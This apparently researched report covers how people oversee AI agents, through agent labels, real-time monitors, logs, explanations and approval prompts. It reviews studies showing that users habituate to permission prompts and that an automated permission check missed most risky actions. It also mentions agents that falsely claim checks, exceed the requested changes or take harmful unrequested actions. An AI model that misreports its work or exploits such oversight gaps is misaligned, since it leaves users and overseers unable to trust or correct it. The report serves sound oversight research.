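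An agent identifier is a label that shows others that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which agent it is. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in an agent's request to a website. A fuller version, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card, could add the agent's permissions, developer, user and safety test results. A bank that received such a label with the invoice payment could ask the owner for extra confirmation, or refuse agents that do not meet its security standards.

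In real-time monitoring, the company that runs an agent, or a service that the agent uses, automatically checks the agent's activity as it happens. The monitor might pause a large transaction until the company confirms that the user approved it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, because the checks must be immediate. A rule that stops first payments to new accounts would catch the fake invoice. The effects of a biased hiring agent might appear only after months, too late for this kind of check.

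Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the company that runs the agent and the services it uses should keep them. The company's log is better for understanding the agent's behaviour as a whole, while a bank's log, for example, shows more about what happened at the bank. The owner can also check the two logs against each other, because a payment that appears in only one needs explaining.

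Chan and colleagues presented these measures as options that needed more research, not as rules to adopt at once. They also saw a gap when people run downloadable agents on their own computers, where no company can label, monitor or log what the agents do.

By the end of 2025, developers had adopted the measures unevenly. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of 30 prominent agents published stable labels and network addresses that let websites recognise them. Six used labels that resembled an ordinary Chrome browser's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify where they came from. The signature could prove to the bank that ChatGPT Agent sent the payment request, but not that the owner wanted the payment.

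For 21 of the agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that users or third parties are told by default that they are dealing with AI. Twelve gave users no way to monitor their usage, or notified them only when they reached a usage limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, public documents did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

### The privacy cost of logs

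A log detailed enough for the owner to reconstruct the payment also contains her e-mail, her supplier's bank details and her spending. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agent becomes information about the person. Companies or governments could use this information for surveillance. It would be easier to collect than information about people's own activities because one company sees everything the agent does.

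Deleting logs early reduces this risk but can destroy evidence. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If the real supplier waited 45 days before asking for its money, the developer's log of the fraudulent payment would already be gone under a 30-day rule. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies could keep logs longer when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases from users' accounts.

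The owner could save the short record of each payment with her accounts and let the rest expire. The short record can show only the last four digits of an account number, which are usually enough to notice a change. Ezell and colleagues similarly propose redacted logs for incident reports, with fuller versions available to investigators on request.

Chan and colleagues would also vary access by the reader's purpose. A researcher counting failed payments may need only totals. Someone investigating a theft may need records that identify the people involved, but would first have to show a compelling need or get a third party's approval. Real-time monitoring can reduce storage, because a monitor can check a message and then discard it, but some rules still depend on stored data. For example, a rule about new accounts needs a list of existing ones.

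### Records and reasons

Even a complete record that includes the model's written reasoning may not show whether the word "urgent" in the e-mail made the assistant pay without asking. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically, which arguably makes their actions easier to follow than those of human agents. But it still calls today's agents black boxes.

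The owner can ask the bank for a recall, warn the real supplier or go to the police without knowing the reason, but she needs to know the reason to decide whether to let the assistant pay next month's invoices.

A record can also help with this if it contains enough for someone to run the task again. The requirements Ezell and colleagues list include the model's complete inputs, the exact version of the model and the system around it, and settings such as those that control randomness. With such a record, an investigator could rerun the payment task without the word "urgent". The owner has neither the model nor the software around it, so the developer would have to run the test or give an investigator access to both.

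## Whether explanations improve trust and judgement

An explanation can make users more willing to accept an agent's actions without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. An experiment can separate these effects only if some of the agent's actions are wrong. Some researchers therefore include wrong recommendations and count how often people accept them.

### Measuring judgement

Let the hit rate H be the share of correct actions that a user accepts, and let F be the share of wrong actions that she accepts. Her correct rejection rate, the share of wrong actions that she refuses, is then 1 − F. A user who clicks "allow" every time has a perfect hit rate but catches no errors.

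Psychologists combine the two rates with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (d′) from bias (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The theory assumes that the user forms an impression of how sound each action is and accepts the action if that impression passes her cutoff. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong actions, in standard deviations. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Bias, c, describes the cutoff and is negative if she leans towards accepting and positive if she leans towards refusing.

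Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct actions a user accepts from 80% to 90%, but she still accepts 40% of wrong actions. Her sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.1 to 1.5, although she catches no more wrong actions. Her criterion (c) falls from −0.29 to −0.51 because she now accepts more actions overall.

The extra hits from this improvement would save the owner of the small firm only about 50 cents per payment, if a correct payment saves her $5, a wrong one costs her $4,800 and 1% of payments are wrong. Another explanation might raise d′ by the same amount by cutting F from 0.40 to about 0.24 while H stays at 0.80, which would save her about $7.50 per payment. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only d′.

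The best cutoff also depends on the stakes. With p (chance of error), B (benefit) and L (loss) as in the approval threshold, the bias with the highest average payoff is

c* = ln[ (p / (1 − p)) × (L / B) ] / d′.

Even with the higher d′ (sensitivity), the owner's best c (threshold for accepting a payment) is about 1.5. At that threshold, she accepts only about a quarter of correct payments, but also only about 1% of wrong ones. An explanation that makes her more willing to accept payments can therefore harm her even if it also helps her tell correct payments from wrong ones.

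### Displays that show an adviser's reasoning

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had people direct simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative, but Plan B was sometimes the right choice. Every participant used three displays. The simplest showed only the basic plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed or coverage, and the third also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

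The table shows the results as Bhaskara (2017) reports them in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency. The values of d′ and c are rough because they come from the group's average rates.

| Display | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 45% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
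| Reasons as well | 87% | 33% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reasons and uncertainties as well | 89% | 19% | 2.1 | −0.2 |

The reasons helped people accept good plans and refuse bad ones, while the uncertainties mainly helped them refuse bad ones. Neither slowed people down or increased their reported workload. However, Bhaskara notes that the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants could therefore safely use the explanation to find fault with the plan. The firm's owner can't safely do this if her assistant falsely reports that it compared the account number with earlier invoices.

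More information can also make decisions worse. Bhaskara describes experiments by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy and an agent recommended route changes. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When the display also gave the age of the fog report, they accepted more wrong recommendations than with the reason alone. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail had created ambiguity; for example, an hour-old report of fog may or may not still be accurate.

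Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students an automated adviser that was right 75% of the time. Each student made 200 choices between two vehicles, with up to 25 seconds for each choice. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could discover it, and conditions such as rain along the route. For half the choices, a simple display showed how much weight the adviser gave each factor. For the other half, bar charts also showed the adviser's calculations. If the adviser had not accounted for rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart.

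| Measure | Simple display | Display with calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Trust, on a five-point scale | 2.41 | 2.60 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for wrong advice. As in the invented example, d′ rose because people accepted more correct advice, but they caught almost no additional errors. Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on incorrect advice.

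The students' shift towards accepting the adviser's advice was sensible in this experiment. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and a quarter of the advice is wrong, the best c at the higher d′ is about −0.5, and the shift moved them closer to it. The same shift would cost the firm's owner money, because her best c is well above zero.

The students had chosen correctly about 83% of the time during 20 practice missions without advice. The rates in the table imply that they were right about 82.5% of the time with the simple display and 86.5% with the calculations. The comparison is imperfect because people improve with practice, but it suggests that the advice added little unless students could see how the adviser had reached it.

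Seeing the calculations may have failed to help students find more errors because they had to notice what was missing. Both displays showed the rain on the map, but students had to compare the map with the chart to see that the adviser had ignored it. Mercado and colleagues put the uncertainty into words, where it is easier to find. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, the adviser also made some errors that did not affect its advice, so students could not choose the right vehicle just by finding an error.

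Some earlier experiments with similar tasks had worse results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and others, who told people how reliable the adviser was before each block of decisions. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable adviser, but did not stop them over-relying on the more reliable one. That result is discouraging for explanations of software agents' actions, because people tend to delegate to agents that are usually right.

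The research as a whole is more favourable. Several reviews cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, including van de Merwe and colleagues' review of 17 studies, find that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, builds on this review and reports an experiment in which 34 ship navigators supervised automated collision avoidance. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload.

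In such reviews, "more accurate" does not always mean that people catch more errors. Only two of the five studies that Bhaskara found in 2017 reported how often people accepted or refused wrong recommendations, so there is less evidence about whether transparency prevents harm than the number of studies suggests.

### Confidence labels

Tatasciore and colleagues showed 67 of their student participants a label on each recommendation saying the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned that these meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. Students who saw the labels were no more accurate, no faster and no more trusting overall than those who did not.

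The students accepted advice less readily when it was marked "somewhat confident" than when it was marked "highly confident". They refused more of the wrong advice (74% compared with 64%), but they also accepted less of the correct advice (87% compared with 91%). The labels did not significantly change how well the students told correct advice from wrong advice.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone with no other evidence should accept advice whether it is right 60% or 90% of the time. The labels would have no value to that person because they would never change the better choice. A student with her own view of the vehicles could still use the labels in close cases.

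Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots responded to ice on an aircraft with advice from an automated system. The system was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low, so pilots had good reason to reject low-confidence advice. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. A common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including the 25% that was correct.

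A confidence label also covers only what the system has information about, which for the owner's assistant does not include who holds the account.

### The cost of checking an explanation

Explanations can also make people rely too much on programs that give advice about text. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions. Participants did better with help from an AI about as accurate as they were, but explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

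Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to make people think harder about such advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, also from 2021, 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to ask for it or wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

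In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they might gain. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI. To check an answer to a hard maze without an explanation, a person has to trace a route herself, but she can quickly see whether a highlighted route runs into a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

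For someone who would otherwise accept an action, a check is worthwhile if

p × s × L > k,

where s is the share of wrong actions that the check catches and k is its cost. If a call to the supplier always exposes a false account, it saves the owner an average of $48 on an irrevocable payment and costs about $5. If she could recall a wrong payment for $50, even a perfect check would save her only 50 cents on average. Reading an explanation for five minutes, at $30 an hour, would cost $2.50, so she would be right to skip it.

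An explanation can also be easy to check but useless. The owner can see at a glance that the invoice matches the purchase order, but this barely helps them judge whether the payment is safe. Designers should make the account number easy to check instead.

### Experiments with language-model agents

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an agent better when they take part in its work. The agent, which ran on the now old model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into an action in a simulation. The 248 participants worked through six everyday tasks, including a credit-card payment and a flight booking. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the six original plans had flaws.

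Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He et al. counted this trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted any other plan. The average score was 0.50, the score someone would get by trusting all six original plans. Among participants who could not edit the plans, about 87% trusted the sound plans and about the same share trusted the flawed ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was therefore about zero.

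That result may make people's judgement look worse than it was, because a flawed plan did not always cause a failure. When the agent worked alone, it succeeded at the credit-card task 78% of the time despite its imperfect plan. A sound plan could also fail. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, and 81% of people in the fully automatic condition trusted it, but only 6% of those runs succeeded because the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The score still counts trust in that plan as calibrated.

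A currency exchange is a clearer case of over-reliance. The plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Every fully automatic run failed, although 89% of participants in that condition had trusted the plan. People were better at judging what the agent had done than what it planned to do, but 52% still trusted the result after execution.

Editing the agent's plans and approving or correcting its actions did not make people significantly better at deciding which plans or results to trust. Editing helped a few participants repair the currency plan, but it lowered the average quality of the three plans that had been sound. Approving or correcting each action raised success on the Japan trip task from 6% or less to more than 20%. Across all tasks, 56% of runs succeeded when people could both edit the plan and correct actions, compared with 54% of fully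 automatic runs. Participants who helped the agent reported a higher mental load.

The experiment varied people's involvement but not the explanation, so it cannot show whether a clearer plan would have helped. Participants also had little reason to spend long checking, because they earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each high-quality plan or correct result. Still, the experiment shows that being able to read and change a plan is not enough for good judgement.

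The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues had a more encouraging result. When the fullest prompt replaced the short description, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 and response bias (c) rose from −0.76 to −0.19. Participants improved by refusing more wrong actions, whereas Tatasciore and colleagues' students improved by accepting more correct advice. The prompt gave participants facts they lacked, while the students could already find the relevant conditions on the map.

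Research suggests that even experienced programmers rely on shortcuts to judge an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that they treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from the plan or the tests miss a fault.

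Users may not notice that they have stopped checking. In a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants could describe lapses in oversight but might not recognise them as they happened. In a second study, 36 people worked with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly failing or subtly wrong. The study recorded their gaze and physiological signals as well as their results, which could reveal lapses that participants would not report in a questionnaire.

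*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* describes how people behaved when researchers planted false information in a chatbot's responses. People who over-relied little tended to read the task carefully at the start, and worked more independently once they had verified a response. Those who over-relied heavily kept returning to the chatbot's responses. This doesn't show that reading the task first prevents over-reliance, since careful people may simply be more likely both to read the task and to check the responses. But it fits Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's finding that people over-rely less when they have to form their own view first.

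### From simulated vehicles to software agents

Researchers can apply the signal detection measures to software agents without change, because a user asked to approve a payment also accepts or refuses an action that may be wrong. People will probably also accept more of a software agent's correct proposals when they can see good reasons for them, at least when the options are few and clear. It is much less certain that transparent displays would help them catch the agent's errors, because the conditions differ so much.

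| Condition | Tatasciore and colleagues | The invoice payment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that are wrong | 25% | Perhaps 1% |
| Source of the explanation | The adviser's calculations | Often text written by a language model |
| Preparation | A 20-minute presentation and 20 practice missions | Often none |
| Feedback | After every decision | Perhaps weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money |
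| Result of accepting a wrong proposal | One wrong choice among 200 | A loss of $4,800 |

The most important difference is where the explanation comes from. When the adviser in the vehicle experiment failed to account for the rain, its chart showed the omission, so a careful student could find the error. A language model's explanation may leave out the fact that matters or describe a check that never happened, and careful reading may not reveal either error. The vehicle results therefore apply better to previews and records generated by the surrounding software than to an agent's explanations of itself.

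The students also got feedback and saw frequent errors, which gave them many chances to learn when the adviser failed. The owner might approve a hundred payments before she sees a bad one, and might discover it too late to connect it with the explanation she read. But she has more at stake than the students did, which could make her check more carefully.

Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies of nuclear operators, soldiers and ship navigators have generally found that these experts perform better with transparency. However, they often monitor a system and intervene when necessary, which is more like watching an agent work than answering separate approval prompts. Few people who use an AI office assistant have comparable training.

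### When higher trust is a success

Transparency does not reliably build trust. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. The group that saw the robot's status and reasoning came to trust it more during the session, but no other group did, including the one that also saw its predictions and uncertainty. In a later experiment with the same kind of robot, which Bhaskara reviews, people trusted the robot more when the display added predicted outcomes, but there was no clear increase when it also added uncertainty.

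A rise in trust is good if it leads users to accept more correct actions without accepting more wrong ones. Mercado and colleagues' fullest display easily meets this standard, because people accepted far fewer wrong plans with it. Tatasciore and colleagues' display also meets it, although it reduced only under-reliance. The students in Boyce and colleagues' study did not have to accept or refuse anything, so it is unclear whether their rise in trust was good or bad.

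The convoy experiments show that trust scores can mislead. According to Bhaskara, trust was lowest with the display that gave only a reason, although people accepted the fewest wrong recommendations with it. Trust was highest with the display that added the age of the report, which led people to accept more wrong recommendations. The differences in trust were small, but a designer who chose between these two displays by trust score would have picked the worse one.

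People who trust an agent more are not necessarily better at judging its results. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants with a greater general tendency to trust automation reported much more trust in the agent (r = 0.70) but were slightly worse at telling correct results from wrong ones (r = −0.17). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which people preferred and trusted models that tended to agree with them, so some users may be satisfied with an agent simply because it never contradicts them.

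How trust affects people's decisions may depend on what the trust is based on. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and others with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based mainly on the swarm's reliability led people to rely on it more, while trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections. A long series of correct payments could similarly lead the owner to approve the next one, even though payments to familiar accounts provide little evidence about a new account.

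An experiment by Zhang and others, cited by He and colleagues, found that calibrating people's trust in AI was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. People also need to know, or be able to find out, something the AI does not know. The owner may rightly doubt the new account number, but to check it she still needs the supplier's telephone number from a source other than the invoice.

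The SAT model's designers recognised that a good explanation should sometimes reduce trust. If the owner learns that her assistant never compares account numbers with earlier ones, she may rate it less trustworthy and start phoning suppliers about new accounts. A survey would record a loss of trust, although her decisions had improved.

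## Approval prompts and the user's attention

An explanation in an approval prompt can help only if the user reads it. The firm's owner would probably read her new assistant's first prompt carefully. By the two-hundredth, after every earlier request has proved harmless, she may click "allow" as soon as the button appears. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from programmers who use coding agents.

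### How an approval prompt works

When the model writes a tool call, the surrounding software can check it against rules before carrying it out. The rules may let some calls through, such as reading a file in the project, and block others. The software holds the remaining calls until the user answers a prompt. If she refuses, it reports the refusal to the model, which can try another approach or ask her what to do. Many prompts also let her allow the same kind of action from then on.

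According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent by default originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A coding agent's approval prompt often shows little more than the command, which may not reveal its effect, as in the Makefile example.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that they tended either to interrupt the user often or to rely on automated review that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In the agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions.

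Users of coding agents often avoid repeated approval prompts by giving broad permission once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had turned off the prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Some users had also written rules that allowed any command beginning with "python". Such a rule looks narrow but lets the agent run any Python program it writes.

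Zhong and colleagues examined 290 incident reports, 80 of which involved actions that the software had approved automatically. According to the paper, some users accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

### Why repetition dulls attention

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something she meets repeatedly. *Let the Agent Do It?* summarises research showing that people pay less attention to computer security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. How people respond also depends on how the browser presents the warning. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and others in which people habituated less to warnings that changed in appearance.

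Studies of Android app permissions found that many users paid little attention to the requests and did not understand them well. People's willingness to share data also depended on the circumstances, so a permission that suits one situation may be wrong in another. A phone app typically asks for access to a fixed set of resources, such as the camera or contacts, but an agent chooses new commands as it works, so its user has to judge the circumstances more often.

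A user may also pay less attention for a good reason. After 200 harmless requests, she has evidence that the next one will probably be harmless too, so reading it closely may not be worth her time. This becomes a problem when a different kind of request appears in the same box with the same button.

Of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. But respondents reported paying more attention when a request seemed risky. For requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 76.6% said they checked more carefully, and 63.6% said they did so for unexpected requests.

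Records of code review suggest a similar decline in attention. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from coding agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' pull requests in the first half of their records and 36.8% in the second half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

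Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this pattern best, because people who had only come to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely as before. But reviewers who find fewer faults will also approve more and comment less. Developers updated the agents during the study, and the researchers had no measure of whether the code improved. Reviewers did change their behaviour, but the study did not establish whether they became worse at catching mistakes.

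### Anthropic's data on Claude Code

To find out whether people miss dangerous requests, researchers have to show them some. Anthropic did this before it changed Claude Code's default in August 2026 from asking the user to using an automated check, and it published the results in the article announcing the change.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many were clicking by reflex. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. When Claude Code asked users to approve a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time.

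The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Users who refuse 3% refuse 30 in every 1,000, though they may still miss the dangerous one. The rate would be alarming only if many more than 3% of requests deserved refusal, and Anthropic says most are probably safe and routine.

The contrast with plans is more informative, but it also has more than one explanation. People may read plans more attentively because they see fewer of them and find them easier to understand. They may also reject a plan because they want to improve it, even if nothing in it is dangerous. A developer who asked for a small repair and received a plan to rewrite the program would reject it, then might allow every command in the revised plan. The two rates show that users push back when an agent asks about its overall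 approach, but they don't show that users judge plans more accurately.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment made for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the approval prompt for one ordinary action showed a clearly dangerous command instead. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

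Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Readers can calculate the full comparison from Anthropic's figures for the cases where the testers and the check disagreed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, requiring approval from both the human tester and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

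Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which makes a late prompt less than a third as effective as an early one at stopping the same kinds of request. The decline fits the research on habituation, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not report how it decided when the command would appear. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt before seeing it, differences between testers would explain part of the decline.

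The test environment probably made people less careful. A harmful command could not have damaged the testers' own files, but stopping to investigate would have delayed their work. A developer who sees a command that would delete her own database has much more reason to refuse. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes can be subtler.

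The 13.6% refusal rate is far lower than the rates in experiments that asked people to judge an agent's actions. With the shortest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests. But half of their requests were unsafe, and they had no coding task to finish. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to how people use agents. The true refusal rate among developers working on their own projects could be well above 13.6%, but the results give little reason to assume it is close to 100%.

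Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, and people who approve manually may do different work. A language model graded the harm. The percentages are not rates for ordinary use because the sample included only flagged sessions.

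Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. In the same article, it promotes the new default as a way to let Claude work longer without interruption, and reports that business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers cannot calculate how well the testers told safe commands from dangerous ones. The surveys and Yu and colleagues' results make a decline in attention plausible, but none of these studies repeated Anthropic's test.

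In an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the check in April on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The check missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

### What 203 developers report

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 about the code agents write and the actions they take. A developer who reads an agent's finished code may see nothing wrong even if the agent exposed a password or deleted another file while writing it.

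Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%). Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Careful code review was therefore a poor indicator that a developer also checked actions carefully.

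Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference persisted after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Learning of an incident is unlikely to make people careless. Developers who know more about agents may trust themselves to step in later, or may work in places where agents ask for permission more often. The survey does not show which explanation is correct, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about incidents will be enough to make them review actions closely.

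The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving requests without close review more often, for six of the seven types of action. People who gave their agents more autonomy tended to check requests less closely.

One habit did go with more care. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of a file line by line, less often waved through four types of action:

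- reading passwords and other sensitive files;
- using personal or confidential data;
- changing the settings of live systems;
- running destructive commands or commands that need special privileges.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. General carefulness probably isn't the whole explanation, because people who said they reviewed code carefully were not more careful about approvals overall. The evidence is only correlational, though, since nobody assigned developers to inspect diffs and then measured whether they caught more dangerous actions.

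Developers do much of their supervision outside approval prompts, and 57% said they watched an agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. This may be because such commands are rarer than misunderstandings, or because developers miss some of them.

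Among developers, 65% wanted agents to check in about changes to critical code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Those who had stepped in because an agent changed too much were more likely than the others to want a check-in when it departed from its plan (59% compared with 34%). A prompt such as "You asked me to fix one file, but I now need to change six" addresses these concerns, unlike "May I run this command?"

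Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and 175 gave usable answers. Two-thirds wanted more reliable work. Some wanted to see what an agent does and why (35%), some wanted permissions and other limits on agents (34%), and some wanted agents' actions to be reversible (19%). At least one of these last three wishes appeared in 59% of the answers. Yet only 20% of all respondents said they kept or audited logs of agents' actions.

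These wishes make sense because supervision can be tiring. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

All these answers are self-reports. Wu and colleagues screened out nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, partly to remove careless and automated responses, and may have lost some genuine ones. They also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. The survey describes users' habits but doesn't show how many of those approvals led to harm.

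### Fewer prompts and standing rules

If repetition dulls attention, removing safe requests might make users notice the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, one of them dangerous, and a user who sees all 100 prompts has a 5% chance of refusing the dangerous one. If a filter approves 90 requests automatically, leaving only ten prompts, her chance of refusing the dangerous request if she sees it rises to 17%. Even if the filter had a 70% chance of approving the dangerous request, her overall chance of stopping it would be 30% of 17%, or 5.1%, which is slightly higher than without the filter. This calculation shows how much a modest filter could help, but it assumes that people become more careful when they see fewer prompts.

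In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tests that assumption with people who do not work in software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions: 11 that the tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

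One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had marked for human review, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. All three groups saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions.

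| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 s |
| A model, with prompts for some actions | 10.0 | 54% | 120 s |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 s |

The model's filter sent every unrequested action to the user, but people with ten prompts refused no more of these actions than people with 18. This is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts alone will make users more careful. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause much habituation, so the experiment is weaker evidence about an agent that asks hundreds of times. Participants may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, since most approved a call to the airport to confirm their flight.

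The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, partly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent made its request. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. They approved 24 of the 56 requests for things they had earlier said they would never allow.

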